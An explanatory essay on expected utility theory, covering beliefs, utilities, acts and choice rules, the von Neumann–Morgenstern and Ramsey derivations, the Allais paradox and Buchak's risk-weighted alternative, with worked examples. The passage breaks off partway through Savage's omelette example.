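# The parts of an expected-utility maximiser: separating beliefs, utilities and acts

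## What are the parts of an expected-utility maximiser?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its basic rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Daniel Bernoulli used an early version in 1738. He argued that a rich man may reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper should not, because the same prize is worth different amounts to the two men. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 set out axioms for the theory. Philosophers treat it mainly as a theory of how people ought to choose. Economists have also used it to predict how people do choose, but those predictions often fail. Briggs notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia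 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* that these failures do not settle whether people should choose that way.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent (a person, a firm, or anything else that can weigh options and act on one) that chooses an act with the highest expected utility among those available. To describe such an agent, we need to know what it believes, what it values, what it can do and how it chooses. These parts are harder to separate in an actual agent than on paper, because we can usually observe beliefs and values only through their combined effect on what the agent does.

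### The formula

Written compactly, the rule is:

choose the act *a* in *A* that maximises E[*U* | *a*, *K*]

Here *A* is the set of acts open to the agent, *U* is its utility function, *K* is what it knows, and E[*U* | *a*, *K*] is the utility it expects from doing *a*, given what it knows.

The standard way of dividing an expected-utility maximiser into parts comes from Savage. *Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, traces it to a distinction between states, consequences and actions. A state is a way the world might be that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. A consequence, or outcome, is what the agent ends up with. In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. A constant act assigns the same outcome to every state.

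An outcome's description must include everything the agent cares about. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this with two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. If the outcomes list only a prisoner's own years in jail, confessing is better for him whatever his partner does. If he also cares about his partner's sentence, the outcomes must include that too, and staying silent may be better.

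The states must also be chosen carefully. Schwarz imagines a student deciding whether to study for an exam, with "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. Not studying is more fun in both states, so it seems the better choice. This reasoning is mistaken because passing depends on studying. Savage ruled out such cases by requiring states to be independent of the act. He also required that the state and the act together determine the outcome, and that an outcome be equally desirable in every state where it occurs. When the same outcome is worth more in one state than in another, decision theorists speak of state-dependent utility.

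The agent's beliefs enter as a probability function, *P*, which assigns each state a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly so), with the numbers for all the states adding up to 1. Many philosophers call these numbers credences. The utility function, *U*, assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Nothing in the theory requires the agent to be selfish; someone may put a higher utility on giving money to charity than on spending it on dinners. If an act leads to outcomes o₁ to oₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, its expected utility is:

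EU(*a*) = *P*(s₁) × *U*(o₁) + … + *P*(sₙ) × *U*(oₙ)

The remaining part is the choice rule, which picks an act once the agent has evaluated them all. An expected-utility maximiser takes the act with the highest EU, or any one of them if several tie. An agent with the same beliefs and utilities could instead follow another rule, such as maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each act. Schwarz objects that a maximin farmer with 100 poisoned sheep would see no point in an antidote that saves 999 in 1,000 sheep, because the worst outcome with or without it is that every sheep dies.

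### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and she puts the probability of rain at 0.3. Her utilities for the four outcomes are as follows.

| | Rain (*P* = 0.3) | Dry (*P* = 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 (sheltered) | 8 (dry, but carrying it) | 7.4 |
| Leave it | 0 (soaked) | 10 (dry, hands free) | 7.0 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so she takes it.

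If she becomes a little more confident of good weather and *P*(rain) falls to 0.2, taking the umbrella is worth 7.6 and leaving it is worth 8.0, so she leaves it at home. (The two acts tie when *P*(rain) is 0.25.) If *P*(rain) stays at 0.3 but she minds a soaking less, and its utility rises from 0 to 3, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.9 and taking it is worth 7.4, so she again leaves it at home.

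A neighbour who sees her carry the umbrella on Monday and leave it on Tuesday cannot tell whether her beliefs or her utilities changed. Both might be unchanged, because she would also leave the umbrella if she had stopped comparing averages and begun to pick whatever is best in the most likely state. Decision theorists call this a problem of identification, meaning a question of whether the evidence fixes a single belief function or a single utility function. One choice is not enough to do so, and how much more choices help depends on what the theorist may assume about the agent.

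### Preferences and the scale of utility

Theorists usually infer *P* and *U* from the agent's preference relation, its ranking of acts or of whatever else it compares. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, start from weak preference, where the agent regards *A* as at least as good as *B*. If it also regards *B* as at least as good as *A*, it is indifferent; if not, it strictly prefers *A*. Theorists generally require the ranking to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if *A* is at least as good as *B* and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.

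Whether completeness is a demanding condition depends on what a preference is. Many economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, an agent that must pick something automatically has complete preferences. If a preference is a considered judgement, completeness is a demanding and doubtful assumption. For example, it is not obvious that everyone can rank a world with two more literate people against a world where two more people reach the age of sixty.

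If there are finitely many options and their ranking is complete and transitive, we can assign numbers to them so that better options get higher numbers. This assignment is called an ordinal utility function. It represents only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

Expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Raising the utility of a soaking from 0 to 3 changed the walker's choice, although her ranking of the four outcomes stayed the same (from best to worst, hands free, dry with the umbrella, sheltered, then soaked). Briggs gives another umbrella case, in which two utility functions rank every outcome alike but favour opposite acts. If only the order of the numbers mattered, which act maximises expected utility would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

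Expected-utility maximisers therefore need a cardinal utility function, in which the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps with lotteries. Suppose the soaking, the worst outcome, has utility 0 and the hands-free dry walk, the best, has utility 10. A dry walk with the umbrella has utility 8 if the walker is indifferent between having that walk for sure and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. If she were instead indifferent when the chance of the best outcome was 0.6, the walk's utility would be 6.

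The choice of 0 and 10 as end points was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each (a positive affine transformation) changes no ranking by expected utility. If we double the walker's utilities and add 5, the expected utilities of the two acts change from 7.4 and 7.0 to 19.8 and 19.0, and their order stays the same. Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to the theory, compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, and an outcome with utility 8 is not twice as good as one with utility 4. Ratios of utilities depend on the scale, but comparisons between differences in utility do not. For the same reason, we cannot tell from two people's utility functions, even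 identical ones, which of them would gain more from the last umbrella in the shop.

Once certainty is set to 1 by convention, probabilities cannot be rescaled, so a belief of 0.3 cannot be relabelled as 0.6.

### Two readings

In the umbrella example, we started with numbers and derived a preference. Buchak points out that one can also take preferences as basic and derive the utility and probability functions from them.

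In the first direction, the theory starts with a walker's degree of confidence that it will rain and her aversion to getting soaked, and her preference results from the two. Utility is then a quantity in its own right. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness; others take it to be strength of desire. Evidence about it may come from sources other than choices, such as introspection. The choice rule needs a defence, since someone could have the same beliefs and desires but combine them differently. Some defenders have argued that expected-utility maximisers do better in the long run.

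The second direction starts from the walker's preferences among a great many acts, including bets on the weather and acts she will never get to perform. If these preferences obey certain axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that some *P* and *U* exist for which ranking acts by expected utility reproduces her preferences exactly. *P* and *U* then only summarise her preferences, so we can't explain why she prefers the umbrella by saying that it has the higher expected utility. To defend the theory, we have to show why anyone's preferences should obey the axioms.

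According to Briggs, contemporary decision theorists typically interpret utility as a measure of preference, which favours the second reading. This does not make them behaviourists, because most philosophers and decision theorists, as Steele and Stefánsson report, regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices rather than as the choices themselves. Whether the derived numbers also correspond to anything in the agent is a separate dispute.

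The two readings differ over what counts as a mistake. Suppose the walker has the beliefs and utilities in the table but prefers to leave the umbrella behind. On the first reading, she has made a mistake, because her preference doesn't fit her beliefs and utilities. On the second, she has no beliefs or utilities prior to her preferences for them to conflict with. If her preferences as a whole obey the axioms, the theorist concludes that the table was wrong and fills in other numbers.

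*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) allows for the mistake by adding sensitivity, the disposition to choose the alternative with the highest expected utility, to beliefs and utilities. Two walkers with the same numbers in the table may differ in sensitivity, so that one takes the umbrella far more reliably than the other. The paper notes that this is only one way to divide up the same choices. In rank-dependent theories, for instance, the weight of an outcome depends partly on how it ranks among the act's other outcomes, so some of what looks like belief or utility under one division is part of the choice rule under the other.

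### Improving one part at a time

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, divided the formula into five parts: the choice rule, the expectation, the utility function, the acts and the agent's knowledge. Belief covers two of these parts, since an agent's probabilities depend both on what it knows and on how well it turns that knowledge into an expectation. Sempere argued that each part can improve while the others stay fixed.

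The umbrella case lets us measure these improvements. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes the umbrella exactly when it rains, so her expected utility rises from 7.4 to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, a gain of 1.4 from knowledge. Carrying a folding umbrella that is less trouble, worth 6 in rain and 9 in the dry, is a new act with an expected utility of 8.1, a gain of 0.7. If she used to pick whatever is best in the most likely state, a better choice rule raises her expected utility from 7.0 to 7.4, a gain of 0.4. She gains the same 0.4 if she had carelessly put the probability of rain at 0.2 and corrects it to the 0.3 that the evidence supported all along. These gains depend on the parts held fixed. For example, a perfect forecast is worth nothing to a walker who owns no umbrella, because she has only one act.

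Utility fits the scheme less well. When the walker began to mind getting soaked less, the expected utility of her best act rose from 7.4 to 7.9. But by her old utilities, the act she now chooses has an expected utility of only 7.0, so the change made things worse. Adding 10 to every utility would raise her expected utility further without changing which acts she prefers. Judging whether a new utility function is better requires a standard outside both the old function and the new one, such as what the agent would value after reflection. Changes to the other four parts can be judged by *U* itself.

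Sempere also claimed that each kind of improvement has diminishing returns. For acts this is plausible if new options turn up at random, since each has to beat the best one found so far. For knowledge it depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster is right with the same probability whether or not it rains. The forecast is useless between 50 and 56.25 per cent accuracy, because even a forecast of dry weather leaves the walker's probability of rain above 0.25 and she takes the umbrella regardless. Above 56.25 per cent, every point of accuracy adds the same amount until the gain reaches 1.4, so returns never diminish. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that the value of information can behave like this quite generally, and Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gave conditions under which the result holds in a much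 wider class of problems.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that accuracy is a poor unit. He measures the amount of information by how far, on average, it moves the agent's beliefs from where they started, and assumes that it arrives in the form most useful for the decision. A small amount of information can then be a one-in-ten chance of a perfect forecast, rather than a weak forecast every day, and that chance is worth 0.14 to the walker. Whitmeyer proves that on this measure returns to information never increase, and that they strictly diminish when two acts are worth considering, as here. The result depends on the information arriving in the most useful form. If it arrives in the least useful form, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost any starting belief, which for the walker includes every uncertain belief about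 rain except exactly 0.25.

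## If the probabilities are known, why maximise the expectation of a utility?

Suppose the walker with the umbrella is sure of her four utilities and that the probability of rain is 0.3. She still needs a reason to compare her acts by their average utility instead of, say, their worst outcomes. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses two types of argument for using the average: long-run arguments and representation theorems.

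### The long-run argument

Long-run arguments rest on the law of large numbers. If someone repeats a gamble many times and the trials are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility will therefore almost certainly collect more utility, over enough trials, than an agent that keeps taking an option with lower expected utility.

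The walker is better off without the umbrella whenever the day is dry, so on any single day the chance of that is 70 per cent. Over 100 such days, always leaving it at home beats always taking it only if it rains on fewer than 25 of them, and the probability of that is about 11 per cent. Over 1,000 days, the probability that always leaving it does better is less than one in a thousand.

This argument requires both the walker's beliefs and her utilities, because it averages numerical utilities over many days, and the expected value that the average approaches depends on the probability of rain. We also have to assume that the utility of a long stretch of days is the sum of the daily utilities. That could be false, since a second soaking in a week might be far worse than the first because her coat has not dried.

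The argument also has little force for someone who chooses only once. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $50 who can either pay for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or fund lobbying that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people and otherwise does nothing. The expected number of cures is 1 for the surgery and 1.01 for the lobbying. A donor who gives once and chooses the lobbying will probably cure nobody. Telling her that many such gifts would do better on average doesn't answer this, because she is making only one. Even many gifts would not help if they all backed the same campaign, because they would succeed or fail together.

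### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applies to a single choice. They start from an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The prizes in a lottery may themselves be lotteries. The agent must have preferences over every lottery that we can build in this way, and it must treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. Its preferences must also obey three axioms:

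- Ordering: the preferences are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks *A* at least as high as *B*, and *B* at least as high as *C*, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between *B* for sure and a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.
- Independence: the agent ranks lottery *L* at least as high as lottery *M* if and only if, for any third lottery *N* and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, it ranks "*L* with probability *p*, otherwise *N*" at least as high as "*M* with probability *p*, otherwise *N*".

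Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no odds could make them worth risking. Some people find this unreasonable because they would not accept any chance of death in exchange for $10. Steele and Stefánsson reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed by a car.

Johanna Thoma's chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates independence with a game whose prize is beer. Someone prefers a 10 per cent chance of a pitcher to a 20 per cent chance of a pint. She then learns that she may not get to play. Independence requires her to keep the same preference, because both options leave her with the same thing if there is no game.

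These axioms justify the lottery method that gave the walker's dry walk with the umbrella a utility of 8, and let us extend it from single outcomes to whole lotteries. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

1. Set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, and find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between the other two. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Ordering and independence guarantee that there is only one, because together they make her prefer a higher chance of the better prize. If it is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.
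2. Now take a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Bangkok and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the lottery she regards as equally good, and she will like the whole just as much as before. The result is a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam.
3. Compare this with a lottery that gives a 0.4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The traveller prefers the first lottery, since 0.45 is greater than 0.4.

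The 0.45 is the first lottery's expected utility. On this scale, an outcome's utility is the chance of the best prize that the agent would accept in its place. Replacing every prize in a lottery this way and adding up the resulting chances of the best prize gives the lottery's expected utility. An agent that obeys the axioms prefers a higher chance of the best prize, so it maximises expected utility even if it chooses only once.

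Like the walker's scale, this one is unique up to positive affine transformation, but only among utility functions whose averages reproduce the traveller's ranking. Squaring the expected utility of every lottery would leave their order unchanged (0.45 and 0.4 would become 0.2025 and 0.16), but the new numbers would no longer be averages of the prizes' numbers.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Thoma notes that they may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, but we must know them to apply the theorem in either case. If we get them wrong, we will also get the utilities wrong. Suppose the lottery in step 1 awards Cardiff if a certain horse wins a race. We put the horse's chance at 0.75, but the traveller, who is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, puts it at 0.6. We would then record her utility for Bangkok as 0.75 when it is 0.6. Savage's later theorem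 derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

The utilities also reflect the agent's attitude to risk. A traveller who chooses Bangkok over a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff may like Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff, or she may dislike gambling with her holiday. The procedure gives Bangkok the same utility in both cases. In Wilkinson's example, a donor may value every cure equally and still prefer surgery that is certain to cure one person to lobbying that has a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. Expected utility theory can represent her preference by giving one cure a utility of 1 and 101 cures a utility of 50. The surgery then has an expected utility of 1 and the lobbying 0.5.

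### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people's preferences conflict with independence. In the version that Thoma uses, the prizes depend on a random draw from 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| *B* | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| *C* | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
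| *D* | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People first choose between *A* and *B*, and then between *C* and *D*. Many prefer *A* to *B* and *C* to *D*. They reason that *A* guarantees a fortune, so even a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing from *B* is too much. They will probably get nothing from either *C* or *D*, so they may as well accept slightly worse odds with *C* for a much larger prize.

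*A* and *B* give the same prize on tickets 1 to 89, and so do *C* and *D*. By independence, those tickets should make no difference to either choice. On the remaining eleven tickets, *A* matches *D* and *B* matches *C*. Anyone who prefers *A* to *B* should therefore prefer *D* to *C*.

Calculating the expected utilities leads to the same conclusion. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of *x*. The expected utility of *A* is 1 and that of *B* is 0.89 + 0.1*x*, so *A* is better only if *x* is below 1.1. The expected utility of *C* is 0.1*x* and that of *D* is 0.11, so *C* is better only if *x* is above 1.1. No value of *x* satisfies both conditions.

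According to Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017), about 40 per cent of subjects made Allais's choices in experiments that MacCrimmon published in 1968. MacCrimmon also showed his subjects a prepared argument for Allais's choices and one for choices that fit expected utility, and asked which was more logical. In one experiment 80 per cent picked the argument for Allais's choices, and in a second, which described the options in more qualitative terms, 50 per cent did. So some subjects who had not made Allais's choices still found the argument for them more logical.

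The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: call the preferences irrational, describe the outcomes differently, or give up expected utility theory.

Savage and John Broome thought the preferences are irrational. They argued that our reasons for choosing one act over another must come from the states in which the two acts lead to different outcomes. Broome recognised that this assumes something close to independence, namely that reasons can be divided up state by state. He added that if rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends, reasons for an act should come only from what it would be like to have done it in each possible state. Buchak denies that this kind of rationality requires independence.

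Describing the outcomes differently works well in some cases. Suppose someone prefers watching a film about Venice to being bored at home, and she enters a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of a trip to Venice. As a consolation prize she may prefer boredom to the film, because the film would remind her of what she missed. This seems to violate independence until we count "the film, with disappointment" as a separate outcome. One can try the same with Allais by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain "nothing". Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of this sort by Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, in which agents can care about what they would have received had they chosen differently.

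The difficulty is deciding which distinctions between outcomes to allow. Someone whose preferences run in a circle could also escape criticism by distinguishing "*a* when compared with *b*" from "*a* when compared with *c*". If every such distinction is allowed, the axioms rule out nothing. Broome therefore allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Whether this rule lets us defend Allais's choices depends on whether it is rational to care about the million one could have had, which was much of the original dispute.

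### Buchak's risk function

Buchak replaces expected utility theory with risk-weighted expected utility (REU). REU keeps the probabilities and utilities and adds a third part, a risk function *r*, which describes how much weight an agent gives to the better of an act's possible results.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, introduces it with a man who is choosing between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of utility 1, a 0.5 chance of utility 4, a 0.29 chance of utility 6 and a 0.01 chance of utility 7. We can calculate its expected utility by starting from the worst result and adding each improvement, weighted by the probability of doing at least that well:

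EU(start-up) = 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

This is the ordinary expected utility in a different arrangement. Buchak's change is to apply *r* to the probabilities:

REU(start-up) = 1 + *r*(0.8) × 3 + *r*(0.3) × 2 + *r*(0.01) × 1

In general, if an act's possible utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, then:

REU = u₁ + *r*(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + *r*(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

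The risk function must take the value 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and never decrease in between. If *r*(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility, and the man narrowly prefers the start-up. If *r*(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, the start-up is worth only 3.10, and he takes the stable job. If *r*(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth 4.88. So people who agree on every probability and utility can still choose different jobs.

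To apply this to Allais, let *r*(p) = p², and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

- REU(*A*) = 1
- REU(*B*) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- REU(*C*) = 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- REU(*D*) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

*A* ranks above *B*, and *C* above *D*, as Allais's subjects prefer. Squaring the probabilities produces this result because a drop from certainty to 0.99 reduces the weight by 0.0199, while a drop from 0.11 to 0.10 reduces it by only 0.0021. With this risk function, any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same pattern.

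The agent correctly believes that ticket 100 has a 1 per cent chance of coming up, but she gives more weight than an expected-utility maximiser would to what happens if it does. Buchak has a representation theorem for this theory too. From axioms weaker than those for expected utility, she derives a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. She restricts the independence axiom to acts that put the states in the same order from worst to best. The theorem therefore separates two reasons for turning down a gamble over money: each extra dollar matters less than the last, and the agent cares more about the worse possibilities.

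Easwaran (2026) extends the theory further in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. He starts from the fact that the weight Buchak gives an outcome depends on both its probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

### Objections and replies

Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that Buchak's theory fails to explain Allais's choices once we describe the prizes realistically. A million dollars is valuable only for the lives it might lead to, and some of those could be bad, so the prize is itself a gamble. Expected utility theory lets us replace this gamble with its average utility, but Buchak's theory doesn't, because the contribution of a smaller gamble depends on the larger one that contains it.

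Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its original utility. When *r*(p) = p², the REU of a gamble equals the average utility of the worse of two independent plays. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, the worse of two draws from the same curve is on average 0.113 below its centre, so *A* falls from 1 to 0.887. Two plays of *B* land on the same prize only about 80 per cent of the time. When they land on different prizes, the worse play is almost always the one with the smaller prize, so the spread barely lowers the average. *B* therefore falls by only about 0.09, to 0.900. *B* is now better than *A*, while *C* is still better than *D*, so the Allais pattern disappears.

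Changing the risk function does not help much. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no function of the form *r*(p) = pˣ restores the pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 restore it, but the agent must then be almost perfectly certain that her life will go better with the million than without it.

Buchak replies that other assumptions are more realistic. For most people $5 million is probably not worth twice as much as $1 million, and she suggests a ratio of 1.3 to 1. She also replaces the symmetrical curves with skewed ones. A million dollars will probably lead to a good life, with a small chance of a bad one, while life without it will probably be ordinary but might turn out very well. With these changes, *r*(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern again at spreads of up to 0.17. She admits that such models are speculative, because nobody knows how most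 people who make Allais's choices view the sums.

Her other reply is that people who answer Allais's questions take the prizes at face value, as thought experiments normally ask them to. If they are right to, her theory captures their reasoning, and if not, they have applied good reasoning to the wrong case. She argues that expected utility theory cannot represent this reasoning either way. This is a fair defence of her theory's account of why *A* is attractive, but it concedes a good deal about practice, because real sums of money have uncertain effects on people's lives. An agent with Buchak's risk function may therefore choose between them much as an expected-utility maximiser would.

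James Joyce offers a rival explanation of Allais's choices. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and the way a choice is presented affects what they count as a loss. Someone offered *A* may already think of the million as hers, and so see the 1 per cent chance of getting nothing in *B* as a loss. Joyce and Buchak agree that this tendency is irrational. Buchak accepts that it explains some people's choices but not everyone's, and cites a 2003 study in which Adam Oliver put Allais's choices to 38 people, with health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen showed the Allais pattern. Of the seven who explained both their choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common. Buchak also notes that people tend to stick to Allais's choices after hearing the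 argument against them, but do not tend to stick to intransitive preferences in the same way.

Joyce also argues that agents with Buchak's preferences will turn down sure gains. He imagines Jacob, who values money in proportion to its amount and has *r*(p) = p². One bookmaker offers Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer separately, Jacob values the bet at 9 cents as a buyer and would want at least 51 cents to sell it. He therefore turns down both offers, although accepting both would have guaranteed him 40 cents.

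Buchak answers that Jacob should consider the offers together. If he knows both are coming, he will compare whole plans, see that accepting both is best, and buy the first bet as a step towards selling it. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he will miss the 40 cents, but he never knowingly rejects a sure gain. This seems a good answer to Joyce's case, because once Jacob has bought the first bet, he is happy to carry out the rest of the plan.

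Her answer is less satisfying when an agent will want to abandon the plan partway through. One worry about theories like hers, listed in Buchak's encyclopedia entry, is that agents will reject free information. Suppose someone facing the Allais tickets, with *r*(p) = p², can learn whether the winning ticket is above 89 before choosing between *A* and *B*. If it is not, the choice makes no difference. If it is, *A* gives her a utility of 1, while *B* gives her a 10 in 11 chance of a utility of 2, which she values at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she will choose *B*. Before the draw, however, she values *B* at 0.9901 and *A* at 1. Accepting the information amounts to choosing *B*, so she would rather not have it. She could resolve to choose *A* whatever she learns, but she would then have to stick to *A* after coming to prefer *B*. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict over free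 information.

The long-run argument is also an objection to Buchak's theory. Over many independent choices, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so even a risk-averse agent may do best by her own standards if she always takes the option with the higher expected value. If she should make each choice as part of the best overall sequence, a rule known as resolute choice, her risk aversion would seem to make no practical difference. The same reasoning applies to an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities make her risk-averse. In Wilkinson's example, a donor whose utility grows with the logarithm of the number of cures prefers the surgery if she gives once, but the lobbying if she gives 10,000 times.

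However, it can take a great many repetitions before a risk-averse donor prefers the lobbying. Wilkinson writes that a donor with *r*(p) = p² switches to it after only 11, but this must be a mistake. Under Buchak's formula, the lobbying is worth about 1.1 and the surgery 11 at that point, and the lobbying does not overtake the surgery until about 320,000 repetitions. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that the argument does not rule out risk aversion. He finds that risk-averse theories can still differ from expected value when two options have equal expected value, when the stakes are unusually high, when the agent has certain attitudes to risk, or when she is near the end of her life and has few choices left.

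### What beliefs and utilities leave undecided

Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, points out that beliefs and utilities are independent in the sense that any set of beliefs can be combined with any utilities for outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about. But fixing both does not fix what the agent should choose, as the example of the man with the two job offers shows. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms include the independence axiom, which leaves averaging as the only way to combine utilities with probabilities. Buchak's weaker axioms allow many ways, one for each risk function. A person who makes Allais's choices might therefore have an unusual risk function, or care about the million she could have had, or be making a mistake. Separating her beliefs from her utilities does not tell us which description is right. For that, we need to know whether rationality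 requires the independence axiom and which differences between outcomes she may reasonably care about.

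## How are beliefs and utilities both derived from preferences?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields an agent's utilities only if we already know her probabilities. Conversely, we can tell how likely she thinks rain is from the bets she accepts, but only if we already know how much she values the stakes. Frank Ramsey found a way to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone in 1926, and Leonard Savage published a more complete one in 1954. Both methods assume a good deal about what those preferences are like.

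### Ramsey's method

The traditional way to measure a person's belief was to offer a bet for money and find the lowest odds the person would take. According to *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018), Ramsey thought this method sound but limited. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so the bets she accepts depend on the size of the stakes as well as the odds. She may also enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake. Ramsey therefore used preferences among gambles of the form "α if *p* is true, β if *p* is false", where α and β can be anything the person values.

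Ramsey begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, which he calls ethically neutral. Suppose the walker with the umbrella does not care how a coin lands, and would like a ticket to an indoor concert next month. Suppose also that she is indifferent between "the ticket if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, the ticket if tails". Since she prefers the ticket to nothing, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We learn this belief before we know how much she wants the ticket.

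This works only if the proposition is neutral. Suppose her mother is ill, and she thinks recovery is as likely as not. The ticket is worth 10 to her if her mother recovers and 2 if not. She would then rather get the ticket if her mother recovers (an expected utility of 5) than if her mother stays ill (an expected utility of 1), and we would wrongly conclude from this preference that she thinks recovery is more likely.

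We can now use the coin to measure utilities. If she is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails", then α + δ = β + γ, so the gap between α and β equals the gap between γ and δ. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the ticket has a utility of 10. If she is indifferent between getting a book for certain and getting the ticket only if the coin lands heads, the book has a utility of 5. A prize halfway between the book and nothing has a utility of 2.5. By repeatedly halving the gaps, we can place any prize on the scale as precisely as we like.

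With utilities in hand, we can measure her other beliefs. Suppose the coin tosses put a free lunch at 3, and she is indifferent between the lunch for certain and "the ticket if it rains tomorrow, nothing if not". Her probability of rain is then 3/10. In general, if she is indifferent between α for certain and "β if *p*, γ if not", then:

*P*(*p*) = (α − γ) / (β − γ)

If she also cares about the rain itself, β and γ must include what rain and dry weather are worth to her.

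This formula measures a belief only if it gives the same answer for every set of prizes, so Ramsey adds an axiom to guarantee that it does. Gaifman and Liu show algebraically that the axiom amounts to the claim that the agent values these gambles at their expected utility. Ramsey therefore assumes much of what a representation theorem is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* add that his definition presupposes that the probabilities of *p* and not-*p* sum to 1. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's representation theorem "somewhat incomplete".

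### Savage's acts

In Ramsey's system, values belong to whole possible worlds, while Savage uses separate sets for states of the world and outcomes. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, suggests calling outcomes "states of the person", which may involve money, health, the approval of friends or anything else the agent could care about.

He illustrates this with a man whose wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he must use it or waste it.

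| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
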